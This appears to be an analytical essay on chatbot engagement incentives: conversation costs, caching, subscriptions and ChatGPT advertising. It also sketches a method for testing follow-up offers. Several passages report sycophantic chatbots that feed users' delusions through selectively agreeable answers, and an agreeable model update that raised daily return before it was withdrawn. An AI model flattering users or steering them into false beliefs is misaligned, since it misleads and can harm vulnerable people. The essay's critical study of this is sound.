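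*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which also covers 19 participants and over 390,000 messages, examined how delusional content carries over from one message to the next. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on them lasted longer. The strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. If that is right, an offer to go deeper does more than lengthen the conversation, because the false claims already in it influence what the chatbot writes next. Starting a new conversation might help, but the study did not test that.

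This kind of harm can occur even when the user isn't acting on impulse. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree. The user could still spiral into false beliefs when the chatbot stated only true facts, because it selected facts that supported what the user already suspected. A person in that position might not regret a ten-hour conversation, so asking users about regret will miss some of the worst cases, at least while the delusion lasts.

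### Telling a useful follow-up from a prolonging one

An offer can be worth the extra time because people don't always know what to ask. A tenant who wants a letter ending a lease may not realize that the notice period matters, and an offer to check it could save a month's rent. An offer to rewrite the letter in three other tones is less likely to help. The tenant might accept either one, and both would lengthen the conversation, so the way to tell them apart is to compare what happens with and without the offer:

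1. Before the conversation, ask each user what they want to get done and how long they would like to spend on it.
2. Assign users at random to an assistant that makes the offer or to the same assistant without it. A tester who wants to vary the number of follow-up questions can borrow from *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), which instructs a chatbot to ask a fixed number, one at a time, and reminds it after each reply how many remain.
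3. Record whether each follow-up came before or after the assistant had answered. A question that the assistant needs answered before it can help is a different thing from an offer made once the job is done.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which version the user had judge whether the task was completed.
5. A few days later, ask whether the user would choose to spend that time again, and check over the following month whether they come back.

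The comparison should include everyone in each group, whether or not they took up the offer. People who accept an offer are likely to be the ones who wanted more, so comparing them with people who declined would make almost any offer look good. Invented results for two different offers might look like this:

| Per 1,000 users | No offer | Notice-period offer | Rewriting offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 700 | 780 | 705 |
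| Average rounds | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Users who later regret the time | 100 | 100 | 190 |

Both offers add two rounds. The offer to check the notice period gets more tasks done without adding regret, while the offer to rewrite the letter nearly doubles regret and gets almost no extra tasks done. If an offer raised both completion and regret, the tester would have to decide how much wasted time to accept for each extra finished task.

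The comparison should include return visits because people who give up on a product spend no more time on it that they could regret. Long sessions and frequent visits don't always go together. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the people with the longest sessions on Zo, an earlier social chatbot, had fewer sessions. Long sessions may have put people off, or some people may like one long chat while others like many short ones.

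A provider could easily run this test, since distinguishing reliably between completion rates of 70% and 75% would take about 1,250 users in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. An outsider can ask whether the provider has run it and what it measured. A family or an office could try a rougher version by tossing a coin each week to decide whether to tell the assistant not to make offers. They would record the tasks they finished and the time they regretted spending.

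Conversations without a task need other measures. Someone who talks to an assistant because they are lonely has nothing to complete, and may enjoy every minute. A tester could still compare how long the person meant to talk with how long they did, and ask them some weeks later about their sleep and how much they see other people. If the person might be delusional, it would also make sense to ask someone who knows them.

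## Work out what a longer conversation costs

If an assistant keeps people talking, its provider pays for the computation behind each extra answer, and the model may have to process the whole conversation again before writing it. By this argument, a provider should prefer shorter conversations.

In *The Enshittification of AI Chatbots*, the newsletter writer daveshap compares the cost of a chatbot's answer with the cost of serving a social media post, which he puts at "essentially zero". He doesn't say how much an answer costs, though, and the strength of the argument depends on the amounts.

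### How a model reads and writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates one token with roughly three-quarters of an English word.

*Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (Arif, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages in producing an answer. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the user's message and everything before it, and produces the first token of its answer. In the second, called decoding, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, each requiring another full pass through the model. A model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate its output in sequence, which helps explain why providers often charge about five times as much for output as for input.

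During prefill, the model calculates numbers called keys and values for each token. It uses them to determine which parts of the earlier text matter each time it generates a new token. Together, these numbers make up the stored attention state, or KV cache.

The model keeps no memory between turns. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), a study of a large cloud provider, explains that the serving system adds all the earlier messages and answers to each new request. If the system has discarded the attention state, the model has to calculate it again from the first word. According to *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026), old text makes up most of the input in later turns, and reprocessing it becomes the largest part of the work in prefill.

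Prompt caching avoids this repetition. The provider keeps the attention state between turns, so the model processes only the new text. This doesn't change the answer. *Cost-Efficient Large Language Model Serving for Multi-turn Conversations with CachedAttention* (2024) estimated that reusing the state could remove up to 99% of the cost of prefill.

### Ten turns and forty turns

Suppose the user writes *u* tokens in each turn and the assistant writes *a*. On turn *t*, the model reads *t* − 1 earlier exchanges and the new message, which comes to (*t* − 1)(*u* + *a*) + *u* tokens. Over a conversation of *n* turns, the totals are:

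Input = (*u* + *a*) × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *nu*

Output = *na*

Output grows in proportion to the number of turns, but input grows roughly with the square of that number, so a conversation twice as long requires the model to process about four times as much input.

Take messages of 100 tokens and answers of 400, or about 75 and 300 words. Let input cost $2 per million tokens and output $10. OpenAI charged developers these prices for GPT-6 Sol in late September 2026, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Over ten turns, the model reads 23,500 tokens and writes 4,000. Over forty, it reads 394,000 and writes 16,000. Both companies charge a tenth of the usual input price for text read from the cache on these models, which gives the last column of the table:

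| | All input at full price | Earlier text at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 alone | $0.004 | $0.004 |
| Turn 10 alone | $0.013 | $0.005 |
| Turn 40 alone | $0.043 | $0.008 |
| Ten turns in total | $0.087 | $0.047 |
| Forty turns in total | $0.948 | $0.246 |

A conversation four times as long costs eleven times as much without caching and about five times as much with it. With caching, writing the answers accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of a forty-turn conversation.

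Both companies also charge $2.50 per million tokens for putting text into the cache. This brings the cached totals to about $0.055 and $0.28, so the longer conversation still costs about five times as much as the shorter one.

The discount for cached text has grown. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists cached text at half the input price for GPT-4o, a quarter for GPT-4.1 and a tenth for GPT-5. Anthropic now charges 2.5% of the input price for it on Claude Fable 5.1, a model sold for demanding reasoning and long agent tasks. At Fable's prices, including the fee for storing text, forty turns cost 4.3 times as much as ten. Each extra answer still costs money, but caching has removed most of the added cost of giving it in a long conversation rather than a short one.

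### When the saved state has gone

The discount applies only while the provider still has the attention state. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it. A developer can pay more to keep it for an hour. In an announcement that Willison quotes on his weblog, OpenAI promises at least 30 minutes for GPT-5.6 and later models. In the example, if the user goes to lunch before turn 40 and the cache expires, that turn costs about four cents instead of one. These terms are for developers, and the companies may manage their own apps differently.

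Keeping the state for longer isn't always worthwhile. Google charges developers $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so storing the 20,000 tokens of a forty-turn conversation costs $0.09 an hour. Reading them again costs $0.04, so storage saves money only if the user returns within about 24 minutes.

Storing the state is expensive because it takes up a lot of memory. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, the state grows by around 36 kilobytes per token, according to Red Hat's *How AI inference works, clearly explained*. The forty-turn conversation would need about 0.7 gigabytes. An 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chip has 15 to 20 gigabytes to spare after loading the larger version of gpt-oss, enough for fewer than 30 such conversations. Providers can move the state to cheaper hardware. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026) describes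 systems that move it to a server's ordinary memory, then to solid-state drives when that memory fills up.

Arif and colleagues tested how often a system with little memory would still have the state it needed. They replayed real conversations, including the publicly shared ones that Yan and colleagues collected, on a system with room for 140,000 tokens. When the system followed the common rule of deleting whatever had gone unused longest, only 12.2% of input tokens came from the cache. The researchers' method, which predicts from the user's purpose whether and when another message will arrive, raised this to 34.6%.

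Even at that higher rate, the forty-turn conversation would cost about $0.70, much closer to the uncached figure than to the cached one. But 140,000 tokens is only enough room for seven conversations of that length. A large provider with plenty of storage could do far better, though outsiders don't know how much better.

### List prices and real costs

The list price that developers pay may be well above or below what the computation costs the provider. Google's price for Gemini 3.7 Flash will double on 1 January 2027, though the computation may not change. Google also halves its prices for requests that don't need an immediate answer. List prices are still useful for comparing different uses of the same model.

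For a single question of 75 words and an answer of 300, OpenAI's prices in late September 2026 work out as follows:

| Model | Price of one exchange |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model | $0.0002 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.0042 |
| chat-latest, listed under ChatGPT | $0.0125 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the flagship | $0.0210 |

The most expensive exchange costs a hundred times as much as the cheapest, so "the cost of a query" has little meaning unless we know which model produced the answer. The table leaves out any reasoning the model generates before its answer and any instructions the provider adds to the conversation.

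Evidence about the underlying costs is thin. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* cites one unnamed person as saying that OpenAI engineers told colleagues they had more than halved the cost of running existing models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*, the engineers applied the new techniques to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, and a few hundred Nvidia chips were then enough to serve them. Those visitors have access to few features, and the saving might be smaller for other users. We can't calculate the cost of each answer from the number of chips without knowing how many questions those visitors asked.

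Reliable figures for feeds are also hard to find. If a 30-second video is 5 megabytes and delivery costs one cent per gigabyte, sending the video costs $0.00005. An answer from GPT-6 Sol would cost more than 80 times as much, and one from GPT-6 Luna about four times as much. Both assumptions could be well off, and a platform also pays to rank and store its videos. The cost difference between a feed and an assistant depends heavily on which model the assistant uses, and with a small enough model the costs might be nearly equal.

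In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe the cost of each prompt as low relative to the enormous cost of training a leading model. An answer can be cheap by that standard and still be expensive compared with a post in a feed.

### How providers limit the bill

Usage caps are the bluntest method. The infrastructure company Yotta Labs (2026) says that ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans include GPT-6 Astra with a weekly or monthly limit on messages. Feeds rarely limit how many videos people can watch, so a cap is a real difference between the products. It also limits compulsive use, though for many people the cap may be too high to matter. And it applies equally to a programmer who needs one more answer and someone who would be better off going to bed.

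Providers can also give a smaller model to people who pay less. In July 2026, OpenAI assigned the mid-sized Terra model to Free and Go users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. If a smaller model makes each answer much cheaper, the provider has less reason to mind when free users keep talking.

Companies can also save money by making answers shorter. *ChatGPT Free Just Got Smarter* reports that a new default model for free ChatGPT users gives answers about 30% shorter in OpenAI's own tests. In the cached example, that would reduce the cost of forty turns from about $0.25 to $0.18. daveshap believes companies also cut the reasoning behind each answer to save money, but he offers only impressions of the products, not measurements.

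Shorter answers save money only if they don't lead to extra questions. Suppose an assistant splits a 400-token answer in two, and the user has to send another 100-token message to get the second half. At full input prices, the provider's bill rises from $0.0042 to $0.0050. The provider therefore has a financial reason to avoid the half-answers in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but it saves less than a tenth of a cent each time.

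A provider can also drop the oldest part of a conversation from the context. If the model in the example kept only the last 4,000 tokens of earlier text, forty turns at full input prices would cost $0.45 instead of $0.95, but the assistant would no longer have access to what the user said at the start.

Trimming doesn't combine well with caching. A standard cache works only when the new request begins with exactly the same text as the stored one, and removing the oldest message changes the beginning. A provider that trimmed a little at every turn could therefore lose the discount and pay $0.45 for a conversation that would have cost $0.25 untrimmed. *Cost-Efficient Large Language Model Serving for Multi-turn Conversations with CachedAttention* identifies this problem. Trimming a large block occasionally would reduce it, but a provider with a good cache may pay least by letting the conversation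 grow untrimmed.

### Chat is cheaper than hard work

Some short requests cost more than long chats, which complicates the argument that providers want to avoid length because of its cost. Providers generally charge for a model's hidden reasoning as output. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a short answer to a hard legal question, the turn costs about $0.20 at the example's prices, nearly as much as forty turns of cached small talk. One picture from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image costs $0.067 at a common size, about the same as 16 plain exchanges with GPT-6 Sol.

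Agents can use far more because they add files, search results and the output of other programs to the conversation as they work. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* says that each turn can add tens of thousands of tokens, compared with 500 in the example, and that the attention state for one session can reach tens of gigabytes.

TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which ran long coding and agent tasks until it reached the weekly limits of OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans. If the $14,000 in the headline is based on list prices, OpenAI's real cost could be much lower. $14,000 would pay for about 56,000 of the forty-turn cached conversations, more than anyone could hold in a month.

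Casual chat may also be easier to cache. Arif and colleagues found that people making small talk tended to reply sooner than people generating code, who may have been reading or testing the output. A quick reply is more likely to arrive while the provider still has the attention state cached. The small-talk conversations also tended to have fewer turns.

So cost pressure can conflict with the user's interests. If two people pay the same monthly price, a provider saves money when one gossips with a cheap model and loses money when the other gives an agent a week of difficult work. Szalavitz's worry about a companion that never tires mostly concerns the cheaper kind of use.

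Voice is an exception. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for conversations with its GPT-Live 1 model, before any charges for other models or tools it calls. An hour costs at least $3, about twelve times as much as the forty-turn text conversation, and an hour every day for 30 days costs at least $90. For now, cost is a much stronger reason to limit long voice conversations than long text ones.

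### A price on engagement, not a ban

Whether a provider profits from another turn depends on what the turn earns as well as what it costs. In the cached example, the fortieth turn costs $0.008. A provider that earns nothing from it loses that amount, while one that earns a cent, for instance from an advertisement, makes a profit and has a reason to encourage another turn. The earnings can also come later, if enjoying the chat persuades someone to keep paying. Anyone using cost as evidence about a product therefore needs to compare it with earnings, and should use the cost of the next turn, since an average over the whole conversation can hide a rise.

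Cost also gives companies little reason to discourage frequent visits. With caching, four ten-turn conversations cost about $0.19, compared with $0.25 for one of forty turns. Without caching, they cost $0.35, compared with $0.95. A company that wanted people to form a daily habit could encourage many short conversations and avoid most of the extra expense of long ones. But suggesting a new conversation to someone caught in a delusional exchange might both save the provider money and help the user.

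Character.AI, a companion app, had good reason to worry about the cost of long conversations. According to a case study in ZenML's database of AI engineering projects, its service grew from 300 generated responses a second to more than 30,000 within 18 months. The company managed this growth partly with custom models and efficient caching, which made conversations cheaper and let users keep talking.

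## Work out what a subscription rewards

Under a flat-rate subscription, extra answers add to the provider's costs but not to its income. If each message costs half a cent to answer, OpenAI keeps $19.75 of the $20 monthly fee from a ChatGPT Plus subscriber who sends 50 messages a month, and $15 from one who sends 1,000. By this argument, the provider should want to finish each job in as few messages as possible.

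Heavy use can even turn a subscription into a loss. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro plan because people used it much more than expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*, 2025). Altman had picked the price himself and "thought we would make some money", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI is losing money because of ChatGPT Pro plan*. He made the claim in a post on X rather than in a set of accounts, and it was good publicity for the plan. But it is consistent with the later test in which SemiAnalysis ran up a bill of thousands of dollars on a plan at the same price.

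### Customers who pay and stay away

Gyms have sold flat-rate access for much longer than AI companies. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier analysed three years of records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who paid the full monthly fee of over $70 went about 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so they paid more than $17 a visit. A ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit, and four in five would have saved money with it. Gym users surveyed separately at a shopping mall expected to go 9.5 times in the coming month, more than twice the clubs' actual average.

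A gym collects the same fee from a member who never comes as from one who comes every day, so it has no obvious reason to keep people on the treadmill longer. That supports part of the flat-rate argument. But the member who costs the gym least is one who never exercises there. By the same logic, an assistant's provider would profit more from a subscriber who forgets about the subscription than from one who gets a good answer in three messages.

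The clubs made a lot of money from members who were slow to cancel. On average, monthly members kept their contracts for more than two full months after their last visit, which cost them $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that someone who had stopped going was wasting $2.33 a day on a $70-a-month contract. If cancelling took an hour worth $10, a rational member would have put it off for four or five days at most. The researchers think people overestimate both how often they will go and how readily they will cancel, though pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the results.

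An unused $20-a-month subscription wastes only about 67 cents a day, which makes it easier to leave running, although cancelling online may take only minutes. Anyone assessing a provider can check whether it reminds people who have stopped using the product that they are still paying.

### When extra messages pay for themselves

The main reply to the flat-rate argument is that a provider also wants subscribers to renew, and people are more likely to renew a subscription they use. PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, describes retention in consumer AI businesses as "behavioral rather than contractual".

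The gym records suggest that use predicts renewal better when people have to decide to renew than when they are charged automatically, as they are on ChatGPT's monthly plans. The clubs' annual contract ended after 12 months unless the member signed up again. Among people who paid full price, those who stayed for a second year went about six times a month, compared with 4.4 times for the whole group in the first year, so the people who rarely went tended to leave. The monthly contract continued until the member cancelled it. Average attendance under that contract fell from 4.4 visits a month in the first half-year to 3.6 in the second, even though members who had quit were no longer counted.

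Suppose a provider persuades a subscriber to send *m* more messages, each costing *c* to answer. Let Δ*r* be the resulting rise in the chance that the subscriber renews, and *V* the value of a kept subscriber, meaning future payments minus the cost of earning them. The extra use is profitable when:

Δ*r* × *V* > *m* × *c*

At half a cent each, 100 more messages cost the provider $0.50. If they raise the chance of renewal by one percentage point and keeping a subscriber is worth $100, the provider takes in an average of $1 more, for a net gain of 50 cents. It would break even if the chance rose by half a point.

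A subscriber could plausibly be worth $100. One who pays $20 a month, costs $10 a month to serve and has a 90% chance of renewing each month is worth $10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = $100, counted from the next payment. With a 95% chance of renewing, the same subscriber would be worth $200. A company therefore gains more from keeping one more subscriber when its renewal rate is already high.

The condition is harder to meet for demanding work. If an agent's job costs $5, it has to raise the chance of renewal by five percentage points to cover its cost. It may well do so if the person subscribed for such jobs, but small talk needs a much smaller increase to cover its own cost.

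A company should credit extra messages only with the renewals they cause. Imagine that 95% of daily users renew and 80% of weekly users do. Getting weekly users to open the app daily wouldn't raise their renewal rate by the full 15 points. Part of the gap exists because people who find the assistant useful both open it more often and keep paying. A company that overlooked this would overestimate what it gains from notifications and follow-up offers, and might push engagement further than its own profits justify.

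### Why habit is worth more than a long evening

Someone deciding whether to keep a subscription is likely to think about how often they would miss it. A single four-hour conversation gives them one occasion to remember, while a few questions every weekday give them about twenty. Both might involve the same number of messages. In these invented cases, a kept subscriber is again worth $100 and a message costs half a cent:

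| Change in one month | Computing cost | Rise in chance of renewal | Provider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 more messages in one evening | $0.50 | 0.2 points | −$0.30 |
| Five more messages on each of 20 days | $0.50 | 1 point | $0.50 |
| Better answers, so 20 fewer messages | −$0.10 | 1 point | $1.10 |

The provider loses money on the long evening and makes money on the daily visits. It makes the most by improving its answers, as defenders of subscriptions would hope. But that may be difficult and expensive, while a daily notification is easy to add. Either change would appear in the billing records as the same one-point rise in renewals.

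Repeated visits can produce a habit that outlasts the original reason for them. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid people to go to a gym several times in one month. After the payments stopped, these people went markedly more often than control groups did. The whole effect came from people who had not gone regularly before, so a provider trying to build a habit might gain most from its light users.

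In one of the two studies, participants' weight, waist size and pulse rate also improved, so a habit that someone else has encouraged can be good for a person. But exercise takes effort at the time and brings its benefits later, so a push may help people do what they already wanted to do. Chatting takes little effort, and a person who opens an assistant out of habit may have no goal that the visit serves.

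### Streaming companies still count hours

Subscriptions did not stop Netflix from valuing engagement or adding advertising. It streamed films and programmes for 15 years on flat-rate subscriptions without advertisements, but it still tracked what people watched and started the next episode automatically. In November 2022 it introduced a cheaper plan with advertisements, and Disney+ did the same a month later. In a letter to shareholders in April 2024, Netflix described time spent watching as its best proxy for customers' satisfaction.

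Streaming and chatting may be closer in cost than one would expect. An hour of high-definition video is about 3 gigabytes, which costs three cents to deliver at one cent per gigabyte. Netflix runs its own delivery network and probably pays less. An hour of steady chat might take 30 messages and cost 15 cents. The assistant costs more, but a small rise in the chance that a subscriber renews could cover either cost.

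Time spent is a better measure of satisfaction for Netflix than for an assistant, though, because people subscribe to Netflix to watch things. An assistant's provider therefore has more reason to ignore time spent, but it could still count how often people come back.

### What OpenAI measures and what it rewards

OpenAI's public statements follow that pattern. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success and said that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and "decide to subscribe for the long haul". On the same day, it began showing reminders during long sessions. In the post's example, users see a question about whether it's a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

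These reminders may well help some people, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI would give up profit to protect its users, because ending a subscriber's long session may also save the company money. A reminder that discouraged people from coming back every day would be stronger evidence, because it would work against a measure OpenAI says it watches.

Press reports suggest that the company also set targets for bringing users back. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had warned staff in October of intense competition. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI never publicly rejected daily return as an aim, so this goal is consistent with its public position. A company could reach it by attracting new people, making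 the product more useful, or giving existing users more reasons to check in.

According to the same report, pre-release tests of the update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 for being too agreeable found that users liked its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. If so, daily return counted in favour of a model that OpenAI soon judged to be worse for people. OpenAI says it has since changed how it uses feedback and is working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether someone liked an answer at the time. Return visits also measure more than that immediate reaction, but in this case they seem to have favoured the overly agreeable model too.

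OpenAI's plans provide further evidence. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI extended its personal agents, called dots, to the $20 plan. A dot runs all the time, monitors connected email and calendars, and tells the user about changes they may have missed. OpenAI also temporarily raised the limits on how much subscribers could use their dots. A provider that saw extra use only as a cost would have had no reason to do either. Both decisions make sense if OpenAI expects dots to attract or keep subscribers. Dots could save users time, but their unprompted alerts also give people more reasons to return.

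### Most users don't pay

The flat-rate argument applies only to people who have a subscription. Mediasat, relaying Business Insider, gives OpenAI's latest figures as more than 100 million paying users and more than 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly 8%. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report, collects earlier figures, from which the shares below follow:

| Date | Weekly users | Paying users | Share |
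|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 300 million | 15.5 million (media estimate) | 5.2% |
| Mid-2025 | 700 million | 35 million (media estimate) | 5.0% |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million | Over 59 million | About 6.6% |
| December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion | Over 100 million | About 8.3% |

The two figures for 2026 include business accounts. Consumer subscribers alone came to about 5.6% of weekly users in February, and OpenAI's December total does not separate consumer subscribers from business ones. The shares are also approximate because someone who pays but never opens ChatGPT counts as a paying user but not as a weekly one. For business accounts, the employer decides whether to renew. An employer paying for 500 accounts is likely to check how many are used, which gives the provider another reason to encourage regular visits.

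A free user has no subscription to renew but may start one, so the same condition applies if Δ*r* stands for the rise in the chance that the person subscribes. With a model as cheap as GPT-6 Luna, 100 short exchanges cost about two cents. If a new subscriber is worth $100, the provider recovers the cost of giving each free user those exchanges if one in 5,000 subscribes as a result. Even without advertising income, a provider may therefore have a stronger reason to encourage use among free users than among subscribers.

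A cap on free use limits the provider's costs and gives people who reach it in the middle of something a reason to upgrade. The provider gains if they want more than the free plan allows, whether that is another page of an essay or another hour of company.

### When customers pay by the token

Anthropic has said that Claude carries no advertising because the company relies on subscriptions and business contracts. Its October 2026 share prospectus shows that flat-rate plans bring in only a minority of its revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the company expects usage-based payments to remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future.

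Anthropic earns more when these customers use more, which is the opposite of the flat-rate case. According to Tom's Hardware's calculation in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers. A longer answer can therefore be more profitable than a short one.

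Most of that money comes from businesses, which can compare the bill with the work done. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said the model cut the cost of each task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers who pay by the token evidently give Anthropic some reason to advertise efficiency. That protection is weaker when a business buys tokens to provide answers to consumers, as the maker of a companion app does, because the business may accept a higher bill if longer conversations bring in more than they cost.

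Metered sales also give Anthropic a reason to restrain its flat-rate subscribers' use while computing capacity is short. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that demand has consistently exceeded its capacity, so a subscriber's extra message may use computing power that Anthropic could have sold to someone else. If serving costs are 15% of revenue, computation that costs half a cent might sell for more than three cents. The 100 extra messages in the earlier example would then cost over $3 in lost sales and earn only $1 in renewals. The comparison is rough, since the 15% is an average across every kind of customer. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, written before the prospectus came out, mentions recent usage limits that frustrated many of the company's customers.

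A subscriber may also be worth more to Anthropic than their own payments. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the prospectus as calling individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude recommend it at work. If one in every thousand retained subscribers led an employer to sign a contract that earned Anthropic $100,000, the average value of keeping a subscriber would rise by $100. That would double *V* in the example and halve the rise in renewals needed to justify extra messages. But people have to defend a recommendation to their colleagues, so this incentive probably favours an assistant that does good work over one that is merely pleasant to talk to.

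An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects the company to drop flat-rate subscriptions and charge by use. Users would then pay for each extra question, which might make them stop sooner, but Anthropic would profit from each one they asked.

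## Work out what advertising rewards

Advertising helps pay for the version of ChatGPT that most users see. According to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*, the free plan and Go, a low-priced subscription, account for the vast majority of its weekly users, and OpenAI shows ads on both. Feeds earned more from ads when people kept scrolling, so critics expect ads to push assistants the same way. But the incentives depend on what advertisers pay for. A company paid for clicks from people shopping for a tent has different incentives from one paid for the time people spend on its product.

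### How ChatGPT's ads work

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company labels each ad as sponsored and keeps it visually separate from the answer. In its example, someone planning a potluck sees a listing for an enchilada kit below the planning tips. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans and the business and education plans have no ads.

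OpenAI chooses an ad by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs auctions for the ad space. Advertisers don't see the conversation, but they receive totals such as views and clicks.

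OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are, and it keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Users can dismiss an ad, ask why they saw it, delete their ad data and turn off personalization. People on the free plan can also opt out of ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day, so OpenAI evidently treats free messages as a cost that ads help to cover.

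At first OpenAI charged advertisers by the view. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reports that the price of a thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. The company then let advertisers pay by the click, and by June pay-per-click ads made up most of the spending, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026).

The ads reached Australia, Canada and New Zealand in April; Britain, Japan and South Korea in June; Brazil and Mexico in August; and the European Union on 24 August. These dates come from a working paper that Rijo (2026) describes in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. By December, the ads were in about 90 countries, by OpenAI's count.

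Other companies have also introduced or announced ads. Microsoft was placing ads in its Bing chatbot by 2023, and Google announced tests of ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, in 2025. In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that xAI would let them pay to appear among the suggestions made by its assistant, Grok. Ads were easier for Google and Microsoft to introduce because people already expect sponsored results in a search engine.

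### How much the ads bring in

Most figures for ad income are annualized run rates, which scale up revenue from a short period to a full year. OpenAI's American ad test passed $100 million on this measure within six weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide As Advertising Revenue Hits $1 Billion*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that it had reached $1 billion.

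EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer gave that figure in early December, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season. The Taiwanese report *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* (聯合新聞網) explains that she extrapolated from a single day, Cyber Monday, when American retailers advertise heavily. Friar said she didn't want to oversell the number. The $2 billion figure is a better guide to an ordinary month.

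Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income:

| Period in 2026 | Ads, annualized | All revenue, annualized | Share from ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August | $1 billion | About $40 billion | 2.5% |
| November, before the holiday peak | $2 billion | $50 billion (unconfirmed) | 4% |
| Cyber Monday alone | $3 billion | $50 billion (unconfirmed) | 6% |

The August share comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. The November total comes from unnamed people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose article appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not verify the total, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. OpenAI calculates it by adding the value of active subscriptions to a yearly projection of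 recent usage. Reported revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion, a pace of $40 billion a year.

In April, OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI will probably miss the first target, since I estimate less than $1 billion for the year by drawing straight lines between the published run rates and assuming that all of December matched Cyber Monday. The second target would require ads to bring in about 50 times as much as they did in November.

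### Paying for time and paying for intent

A feed shows ads to people who came for something else. Its income is roughly:

Revenue = minutes of use × ads per minute × price per view

A search engine earns most when someone types "waterproof tent" and clicks a shop's ad, so its income is closer to:

Revenue = commercial questions × clicks per question × price per click

Suppose a feed shows one ad a minute and earns a cent for each. It earns 60 cents from an hour of scrolling and another 60 from a second hour. Now suppose a search engine earns a dollar per ad click, and someone asks it three shopping questions, with a 10% chance of clicking an ad each time. The expected income is 30 cents, whether the person spends two minutes or an hour on the questions.

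OpenAI describes its ads as the second kind. Its head of global ads solutions, Dave Dugan, a former Meta executive, told reporters that people are "not coming to ChatGPT to scroll", according to PYMNTS. Dugan was selling advertising space, but the shift to paying per click supports his claim. An advertiser who pays per click neither benefits from nor pays for the time a user spends lingering without clicking.

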